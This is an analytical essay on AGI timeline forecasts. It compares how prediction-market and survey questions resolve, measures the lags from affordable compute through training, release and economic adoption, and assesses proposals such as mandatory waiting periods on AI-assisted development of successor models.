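| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions |

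The conditions can change while people are forecasting. Manifold's copy of the harder test requires an average of 90% across the exam subjects and at least 75% in each one. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, includes only the 90% average, so Metaculus seems to have relaxed the rule. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would fail Manifold's version and pass Longterm Wiki's.

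The forecasts have moved much more than the rules. The ranges below cover the middle half of the crowd's probability.

| Source and date of forecast | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
| Longterm Wiki, March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
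| Metaculus, June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

The median date for the harder test moved more than three years later during 2025, then returned to within two weeks of where it started. The gap between a compute model's date and "the Metaculus date" can therefore change by three years depending on when someone looked up the crowd's forecast.

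The gap between the two tests has also narrowed, from five years and eight months in October 2025 to three years and two months a year later.

The October 2026 forecast for the easier test gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which has now passed. Those predictions could still turn out to be right, because the rules allow backdating. If judges decide in 2027 that a system first described in August 2026 met all the conditions, the question resolves to August 2026.

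### When nobody runs the test

A system may have an ability long before anyone tests it the way a question requires. The Atari condition, for example, requires someone to let the system learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, using the standard controls, and record how long it plays. A company that sells programming tools has little commercial reason to run this test.

The SAT condition could take even more work to meet as written. A model trained on much of the web may have been trained on far more than ten SAT exams, in which case a perfect score wouldn't count. The developer would then have to remove the extra exams from the data and train a new model, even if everyone agreed that the existing one could do the maths.

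*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent: the judges, who can change their questions to exploit any weakness they notice. Somebody also has to recruit the judges and human contestants and get the AI to pretend to be a person, which commercial chatbots usually avoid.

The crowd's forecast for the easier test has already been too early once. When a trader opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus estimate was 18 October 2025. Another trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single unified system. The Metaculus question was still open after October 2025. From the outside, it's hard to know whether the systems of that time lacked an ability or nobody had run the tests.

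A testing delay doesn't always make the resolution date later. Suppose a company publishes a paper in January 2028 on a new system that can already pass all four tests. If testers confirm this a year later and the judges accept the original paper as a description of the system's capabilities, the question still resolves to January 2028, although forecasters wait an extra year for their scores.

The rules don't specify how complete the first description has to be. If the paper never mentioned Atari games, the judges might decide that the public learned about the relevant capabilities only from the tests, and the date would then be January 2029. If testers skip that system and instead choose a successor that the company announces in June 2029, the date is 17 months later than it could have been.

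A developer can avoid most of this delay by stating that its system meets the conditions, but only if it cares about the question and people believe the claim. For the harder test, the developer would also need to know that its software could build the model car. A company without robots would probably need a partner to find out, although one successful demonstration would be enough.

A system may also pass the tests without being what most people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves on whether its author feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, and traders gave a 76% chance that the author would not. The market was tiny and depends on one person's opinion, but it shows why an announcement could settle the Metaculus question before AI has the ability that a compute model is meant to date.

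Samotsvety avoided the testing and announcement delays by forecasting the date of development, but outsiders have no reliable way to check that date.

### When a company announces AGI

Some prediction markets need only a company's statement to resolve. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page from the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, lists the rules of one such market on the exchange Kalshi. The market pays out if a company "officially announces that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence". Claims of "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems don't count. The company may be private, as long as its identity is verifiable and at least two of the listed news organisations have covered its business.

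The market could therefore resolve "yes" even if no system has the ability. If a start-up with two newspaper profiles announced that its ordinary chatbot was AGI, traders who had bet on "yes" would win. They would lose, even though the ability existed, if a company built a system that could do every office job but called it an "AGI-level assistant".

In June 2026 traders put the chance of an announcement at 64% before 2029 and 71% before 2030. That month, Metaculus users gave only a 25% chance that a system would meet the harder test before late March 2029, and their median date was February 2033. Some of the difference is probably due to the resolution rules, because claiming AGI is much easier than building a robot that can assemble a model Ferrari. The two groups may also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

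The chance of an announcement also depends on which companies count. For OpenAI alone, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030 in April 2026. That market resolves on OpenAI's own announcement. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the market's rules don't require the announcement to meet that definition.

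Companies may have reasons unrelated to the technology to claim they have achieved AGI or to avoid claiming it. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, explained that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had a clause that depended on knowing when OpenAI had achieved AGI. Declaring AGI could therefore have had contractual consequences until the companies removed the clause in April 2026. Removing it could make an announcement more or less likely without any change to the AI systems.

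Traders on Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* disagreed about what had to happen before the market could resolve. One cited reports that OpenAI needed to make $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI, and concluded that a claim was several years away. Another answered that the market would resolve if the company or a top executive made the claim, whatever the contract required. By late October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that any major AI lab would claim AGI that year.

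The Information found a similar difference between markets on AGI announcements and markets on AGI itself. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11–15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive before 2036. Treating the announcement odds as a forecast of the technology would give a much earlier date than using Manifold's forecast.

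### What AI researchers consider feasible

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports two forecasts from the survey that might seem to measure a deployment lag.

The first forecast is for "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The second is for "full automation of labor", when "all occupations are fully automatable". That forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

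The instructions for both questions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69-year gap between the medians should not reflect the time needed to put capable machines to work. An occupation counts as automatable once machines "could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people, even if every employer keeps its staff. Since jobs are made up of tasks, machines should become able to do every job at about the same time as they become able to do every task.

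Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but suggest it may come from how they asked the questions. They told only the researchers forecasting machine intelligence to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those forecasting full automation first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

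In the 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues added that some respondents may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. Others may have read "full automation" as adoption, despite the instructions. If so, their answers included a deployment lag, but nobody can tell from the results how many respondents included one or how long they expected it to be.

Changing how a question is asked can move the median forecast by many years, although the effect the survey measured directly was much smaller than 69 years. For high-level machine intelligence, half the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave the corresponding years. Their forecast reached 50% after 17 years. The other half received fixed years and gave probabilities, and their forecast reached 50% after 34 years. Both groups had the same definition of high-level machine intelligence.

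The gap between the two milestones also changes too much between surveys to measure adoption time. It was 104 years in the 2022 survey, when the medians were 2060 and 2164. If it measured how long firms take to adopt new technology, the researchers would have had to shorten their estimate of that time by 35 years in little more than a year.

A feasibility date can come slightly before a development date. For individual tasks, such as folding laundry, the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". This is close to Davidson's use of "readily", except that the year is for building the system rather than adopting it.

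Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group, many of them early in AI careers, that used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence as the researchers surveyed in 2023. Half of the group expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Their typical date was 17 years earlier than the researchers', though some of the difference may come from AI progress between the surveys.

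### When a product is on sale and a panel agrees

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about a "commercially available AI system". The system must beat a professional in the top tenth of each mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

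The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

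The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. An expert who gave these medians would put the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Comparing 2050 with an ordinary median therefore makes the experts' forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

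This forecast requires the system to be "commercially available", so it dates the first release, one step after the Metaculus questions. The panel might agree later than that if members need time to use the system and compare it with skilled workers, or too early if they overestimate what it can do. A similar question in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required only one judge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to affirm that AGI existed.

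The definition limits the cost of running the AI but lets it cost more than a human worker. If an accountant costs $60 an hour, the AI may cost up to $300, while the AI Impacts definition requires it to cost less than $60. If running costs halve every year, they fall from $300 to $60 in a little over two years, so two forecasts that otherwise agree could differ by that much. The AI Impacts definition also covers physical tasks, which could make the difference much larger.

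### Growth above 15% a year

Forecasters in the same tournament estimated how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a year. A developer could train, announce and release a system that matched people at every task, and the question still wouldn't resolve until enough firms had used it to increase output. At 15% a year, the economy doubles in about five years. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires growth of about 32% a year, so the economy would pass the tournament's threshold first.

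A growth question can also resolve for reasons unrelated to AI. If a disaster cut world output by 15% in one year, a full recovery the next year would mean growth of almost 18%. Conversely, AI could do a large share of the world's work without ever pushing growth over 15%. Metaculus users expected growth of only about 7% a year five years after AGI.

Each forecast can be placed on the eight-step chain as follows:

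| Forecast | Event that counts | Place in the chain | How the event and the ability can come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, machine intelligence and full automation | Machines could do all tasks or all jobs better and more cheaply | Before or at step 3, the end of training | Respondents may think of adoption despite the instructions |
| Samotsvety | Somebody has developed the system | Step 3, the end of training | Outsiders may not know that it exists |
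| Metaculus, easier and harder tests | A public description of a system that meets the conditions | Step 5, the announcement | Nobody runs the tests, or a system passes without being AGI |
| Kalshi, any company or OpenAI | A company states that it has achieved AGI | Step 5, with no need for steps 1–4 | The company exaggerates, or avoids the term |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Most of the panel agrees that a qualifying system is on sale | Step 6, the release, or later | The panel takes time to agree, or misjudges the product |
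| Tournament question on growth | The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | Step 8, a changed economy | Firms adopt AI slowly, or growth has another cause |

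## How long does it take to get from affordable compute to a trained and released model?

A Metaculus question on general AI resolves when a developer announces a system, which happens four steps after the compute for it becomes affordable. Developers have gone through those steps often enough that outsiders can time some of them, although companies keep many of the dates private. Cases from before 2025 may not match how laboratories work now.

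### The wait before AlexNet and GPT-3

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in deep learning. It took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards that together cost roughly $1,000. Each card could perform about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per second. If the cards ran at a third of that speed, the whole run took

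2 × 1.6 × 10^12 × 1/3 × 475,000 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

A large laboratory could have bought that much computing by 2004 at the latest. Virginia Tech's $6 million cluster of Macintoshes, which performed 10^13 operations a second, would have done the computation in about 14 hours. If the cluster had a working life of three years, 14 hours of it cost about $3,000. A neural network would probably have used the machine less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed the cost would have been about $30,000.

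So a shortage of money doesn't explain those eight years. Part of the delay came from a lack of data, because AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, which researchers first presented in 2009. AlexNet also relied on a simpler kind of artificial neuron, a new method to stop the network from memorising its training images, and code that Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote to run it on graphics cards.

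GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. At the price of AlphaStar's training run, about $1 million for 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, it would have cost roughly $2.4 million. At Cotra's rate, with the price of computing halving every 2.5 years, the same run would have cost nearly $10 million in 2015 and nearly $40 million in 2010. If $10 million was the most a big laboratory would have risked on one experimental run, GPT-3 became affordable five years before OpenAI announced it. Five years is probably too long, because the price fell in jumps, and one of the larger ones came in 2017, when Nvidia began selling chips with circuits designed for neural networks.

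There was plenty of text to train on in 2015, but OpenAI lacked the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses. Google researchers published it in 2017. OpenAI then built two smaller models, in 2018 and 2019, because it wanted evidence that the design was worth the money before it paid for GPT-3.

Nobody should add waits as long as these to an affordability date like Cotra's, because her model already counts algorithmic progress. With the algorithms of 2015, a network as good as GPT-3 would have needed far more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP. In the image-recognition study that Cotra relied on, the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. If language models improved as quickly, the cost of matching GPT-3 fell each year by a factor of

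2^(1/2.5) × 2^(12/16) ≈ 2.2

At that rate the cost dropped below $10 million in the middle of 2018, less than two years before the announcement. The same correction makes little difference to AlexNet. Eight years of worse algorithms would multiply the compute needed by 64, but that would still have cost only about $200,000 in 2004. The correction is doubtful that far back, though, because Yudkowsky was probably right that researchers of the time couldn't have done much with extra compute.

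| | AlexNet | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^17 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Year announced | 2012 | 2020 |
| Affordable with the system's own algorithms | 2004 or earlier | About 2015 |
| Affordable with the algorithms of the day | Probably 2004 or earlier | About 2018 |
| What was missing | Labelled images, training methods, code for graphics cards | The transformer, then evidence that larger models paid off |

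Both systems are famous because they surprised people, and surprising results could often have been achieved earlier. Most systems are larger or improved versions of their predecessors, so their developers should have less to wait for once the compute is affordable.

### How much of the budget goes into one run

AI labs now have far more compute than they use for any one model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. That is a yearly rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

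The training runs are much smaller. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took "considerably less", according to the article as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The compute total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

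An Nvidia H100 chip provides about 10^18 FLOP per dollar if it runs at full speed for a year. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $250 million, or 0.6% of Anthropic's current annual spending on compute. Cotra allows a fifth of a project's money for the final training run. A fifth of Anthropic's annual compute spending would be $8 billion, 32 times the cost of 10^26 FLOP.

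If effective compute grows tenfold a year and a developer keeps using the smaller share for each run, it will reach any given amount of training compute about a year and a half after it could first have paid for it, because growing by that factor of 32 takes about that long (10^1.5 ≈ 32). But much of Anthropic's compute serves customers. If half of it does, the factor is 16 and the delay is 1.2 years.

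These figures may exaggerate the gap, because Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Other companies may also use more compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He couldn't check this because the major laboratories keep their training compute secret.

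OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, suggests a smaller gap. Epoch AI estimated that it cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. The training cost was nearly 6% of that spending, or between a quarter and a third of the share Cotra allowed. The same calculation gives a delay of about six months.

Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, put about 12% of its 2025 research compute (plausible range 6–24%) into final training runs, not counting its Hailuo video models. OpenAI's share was similar. The 12% covers all of those final runs, whereas Cotra allowed 20% for a single one. Most of the rest goes to experiments. So when Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on training models, that doesn't mean any one model cost close to that much.

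One reason for holding back is that a larger run may not be the best use of the chips. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well after pre-training, but differences in later training led them to score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparisons are rough because the test settings varied, but they would give a developer good reason to spend the next billion dollars on something other than a larger pre-training run.

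Cotra's trends imply that the largest run of 2026 would cost about $1.4 billion and use about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most Claude models therefore used less than a seventh of the compute she expected for the largest run, even though Anthropic spends nearly thirty times $1.4 billion on compute each year. The delay of six to eighteen months results from how laboratories choose to use their chips rather than from a physical limit. A laboratory that became convinced a run thirty times larger would produce AGI could mostly eliminate the delay by taking chips away from experiments and customers.

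### Chips, buildings and the length of a run

Once a developer decides to make the attempt, it has to get the chips. Epoch AI estimates that this takes almost no time if the company rents less than $30 million worth, and about six months if it buys up to $1 billion worth. A $3 billion investment requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build. A $10–30 billion investment may require a very large data centre and a dedicated power plant, which take two to three years.

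Actual construction times fit these estimates fairly well. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure is xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI estimates the dates from satellite images, permits and company statements. It uses the earliest date by which it expects a site to have reached each size, so the true times could be somewhat longer.

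xAI built the first Colossus much faster, in 122 days in 2024, after hearing that it would take 24 months, according to the investment firm BOND. But the site was much smaller, and xAI started with an empty factory.

Building a new data centre delays a training run only if the developer's existing ones are too small. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a one-gigawatt site can power about 700,000 of them. They would perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days at 40% of full speed. A run of 10^28 FLOP would keep the site busy for more than a year, so a developer would want several such sites or better chips. Construction therefore matters most for the very large runs that compute models tend to forecast. Even for those runs, companies order buildings years ahead, so part of the construction time will usually have passed before the run becomes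 affordable.

The training run itself takes months. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, on up to 16,000 H100s and reported using about 31 million chip-hours, which implies at least eleven weeks of training. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in under two months on about 2,000 chips. Both models are already old, and the leading American laboratories rarely publish such figures.

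There is also a theoretical reason to expect runs to stay short. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and is stuck with whatever chips and algorithms it has when the run begins. Starting earlier gives it more time, but starting later gives it better equipment. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a run that lasts L years and ends on the chosen date accumulates an amount proportional to

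L × g^(−L)

which is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln g. With tenfold annual growth, the best length is 0.43 years, or about five months. A three-month run still achieves 88% of the maximum, while a twelve-month run achieves only 63%. A developer loses little by keeping runs short, especially since a short run also leaves the chips free for other work.

Epoch AI made this argument in 2022 and concluded that runs longer than 14–15 months wouldn't make sense. In the worked example of Cotra's model, growth by a factor of 2.35 a year gives a limit of 14 months. Faster growth since then has shortened the limit. The argument assumes that developers can't improve a run partway through. In practice they often can, for example by adding chips or continuing to train an older model, but this gives them even less reason to delay a release until one enormous run is over.

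### From the end of training to release

Hadshar, who worked on the comparison between Cotra's inputs and the tournament's, quotes a note from Cotra's 2020 report. In it, Cotra expected a "non-trivial delay" between the first completed training run of a given size and the first published one, and wrote that her forecasts were "about the former". She guessed that some company had already completed an unreleased run two to eight times as large as AlphaStar's, at a cost of $2–8 million.

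The note affects how much time a forecaster should add to her affordability dates. If her spending forecast for a given year covers training runs completed that year, the affordability date already includes the months of training, but not the time for testing, announcement and release.

GPT-4 is the standard example of that last delay. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and announced it seven months later, in March 2023, after testing and adjustment. The lag from announcement to release was negative, because Microsoft's Bing search engine had already been running an early version publicly for five weeks. Microsoft confirmed this only on the day of the announcement.

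GPT-3 followed the usual order, but its release took longer. OpenAI described the model in May 2020, gave selected developers access in June and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. The lag between announcement and release was a couple of weeks or eighteen months, depending on what a forecasting question counted as a release.

The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. METR (2026) tested it beforehand and dates its observations to 23 September, so a working version existed at least 47 days before the release. METR's later work calls that version "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic kept developing it, so the final version may have been ready for less time than that. METR (2026) had access to the previous model, Mythos 5.1, for ten business days before deployment, but that covers only METR's part of the testing.

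Mythos 5.2's seven weeks is much shorter than GPT-4's seven months, but two cases aren't enough to establish a trend. Mythos 5.2 was an upgrade to an existing model, while GPT-4 was a new generation. OpenAI also had much less practice at releasing models in 2022.

During testing before its release, the new model helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A model can thus do valuable work, including work on AI itself, weeks before a forecasting question that requires a commercial release could resolve.

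It can also be unclear what counts as the release. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. A forecasting question about office work could resolve based on Fable straight away. If a question required a skill that Fable's safeguards block, forecasters could disagree about whether Mythos is "commercially available", since organisations must apply to use it.

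Outsiders may also hear about a model before its release but learn little about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared four days before Mythos 5.2 came out and discussed the early version under its code name. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. If companies treat a future AGI the same way, forecasters will barely be able to date its development, even though they can easily date its release.

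### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

So far these delays have come from practical problems or commercial choices, but some people now want to add one deliberately. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, outlines legislation meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight. The legislation would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend this period.

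The wait comes between one model's development and the work on its successor, so it would not lengthen the step from training to announcement or release. A company could sell the model to accountants on the day training finished, while its own researchers still couldn't use it to improve the next model. The wait would slow algorithmic progress, which would delay both the next system's affordability date and its development date. Adding 60 days to a model's release date would therefore put the delay in the wrong place.

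Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on improving future models, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Such a rule would change nothing if researchers normally waited longer than two weeks, so it suggests that internal use can begin within days of the end of training.

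As with any slow deployment of early AI, a single 60-day wait delays advanced AI by only 30 days if the new model doubles the speed of research. But the wait applies again to each new model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the total delay, assuming that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
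|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked further ahead, to superintelligence. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, two to three times the length of a single wait. The delays stay this short because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The two analyses agree well, but both used the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent evidence. Lifland also stressed that the uncertainty around his medians was wide.

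Häggström, a mathematician, thought 14 days was hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the dangerous level of capability. Even if each generation were delayed by the full 14 days, that would add only 84 days.

The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) says in *AI* that Anthropic is delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Developers rarely announce that they are putting off a run they can presumably afford. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought that estimate was slightly too low. Other research continues during the six weeks, and the run can use what researchers learn in that time. A delay to one step can therefore delay the final result by much less.

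Other proposals would affect different steps. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a commercial release or an internal training run that poses an unacceptable risk. This could delay a finished system for any length of time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers move compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Such a cap would widen the gap between what a laboratory can afford and what it attempts. None of these proposals is law.

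### The measured ranges

A developer that already has the chips and data could start a training run and release the model publicly in roughly four to ten months. This estimate assumes a run of two to three months, followed by a gap before release like the seven weeks for Mythos 5.2 or the seven months for GPT-4. If the developer also limits each run to its usual share of spending, the release comes between ten months and two and a half years after it could first have paid for the run.

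Less of this delay needs to be added to Cotra's 2052 date, which already includes developers' spending choices and the time for the training run. If only compute is missing, the only delay that clearly still needs to be added is the seven weeks to seven months after training. The older cases show how much that condition matters, since a missing idea or dataset delayed AlexNet longer than all the other steps combined.

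| Link in the chain | Measured or estimated time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable to attempted, when an idea or data is missing | About 2 to more than 8 years | GPT-3 and AlexNet, allowing for older algorithms (history) |
| Affordable to attempted, when a developer spends below its limit | About 6–18 months | Calculated from GPT-4.5 and the 2026 Claude models |
| Getting the chips | Almost nothing to 6 months for existing capacity; 1–3.6 years for a new one-gigawatt site | Epoch AI's estimates and construction records; part of this can overlap with earlier steps |
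| Start to end of training | About 2–3 months | DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 (history) |
| Trained to used inside the company | Possibly days | Inferred from Anthropic's 14-day rule |
| Trained to released | About 7 weeks to 7 months | An early version of Mythos 5.2; GPT-4 (history) |
| Announced to open to everyone | From 5 weeks before the announcement to 18 months after it | GPT-4 in Bing and GPT-3 (history) |
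| Trained to used for building the next model, under the proposed law | At least 60–90 days | Amodei's proposal; the total delay to advanced AI would be about 2–5 months |

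## How long does it take to get from a released system to economy-wide effects?

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, but most published dates are for when a working system exists. Davidson's 2043 date is for when organisations could "readily" hand over every cognitive task to AI, and AI Impacts told the researchers it surveyed to ignore adoption. A developer that lacks only compute can release a system within months or a few years of the training run becoming affordable. People and firms then have to use the system widely enough to change the economy, which took decades with earlier technologies.

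### Electric motors in American factories

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but productivity in American factories didn't surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had raised productivity so little. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) compared electricity's share of factory power with total factor productivity, which measures output relative to the labour and capital used. In manufacturing, productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. In that decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

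Factory owners had electric motors long before the 1920s, but they often put them in buildings designed for steam, where long overhead shafts and belts carried power to the machines. An electric motor turned each section of shafting, and the machines stayed where they were. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. But it rarely paid to scrap an old factory that still worked, so many owners waited until the investment boom of the 1920s to make the change.

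Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital. Besides electricity, David and Wright credited expensive labour, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier.

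The delay of nearly forty years also overstates the adoption lag, because electricity was still improving. Power companies' rates fell substantially only after 1914–17, as large regional stations replaced generators in individual factories. The surge followed within about five years. A forecaster who starts from a finished AGI should arguably use a lag closer to five years than to forty. But factory owners had been experimenting with motors for decades by 1917, and firms won't have had decades of practice with AGI when it is released.

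Electricity's effect was also much smaller than the one in Cotra's definition. Total factor productivity in the whole private economy rose by about 22% in the 1920s, or 2% a year.

### How long countries took to adopt new technologies

Factory electrification is a single case in one country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, covering transport, communications, computing, health care, steel and electricity. It estimates how long after a technology's invention each country adopted it. The data mostly recorded how much people used a technology, such as the number of trucks, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption date from the shape of the usage curve. In their model, the first few versions of a technology add more to productivity than later ones, so growth in use slows in a predictable way. They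 used the extent of this slowdown to estimate how long ago a country started using the technology.

An earlier version of Comin and Hobijn (2010) gives an average lag of 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. The published version gives an average of 45 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extends the method to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, and gives an average of 41 years.

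The 45-year average lag is a poor estimate of the time from an AGI's release to its economy-wide effects, because it includes countries that were very poor when a technology appeared and is measured from the invention, when the technology may still have been crude. Lags have also been getting shorter for two centuries. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that differences between countries in the use of a technology shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

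A short wait before first use doesn't guarantee heavy use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) reports that the lag between rich and poor countries in adopting new technologies has shrunk, but the gap in how much they eventually use them has widened.

Heavy use of AGI in many countries matters if a forecast is about the world economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it alone adopted AGI while the rest of the world kept growing by 3% a year, the American economy would have to more than double in one year to bring world growth to 32%.

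### The productivity J-curve

Even after firms adopt a technology, its benefits can take years to appear in productivity statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. It buys an AI system and moves ten workers from production to redesigning its procedures and sorting out its records, so it makes 90 units a year for two years. Then the ten workers return to production, and with the new procedures the firm makes 120 units a year. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, stays at that level for the second year, and then rises by a third, so a graph of it looks roughly like a J.

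National accounts mostly treat the redesign as a cost, even though it creates a valuable asset for the firm. They therefore understate productivity while firms are reorganising and overstate its growth later, when firms benefit from the uncounted asset. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve. They estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would raise American productivity 15.9% above the official figure for the end of 2017.

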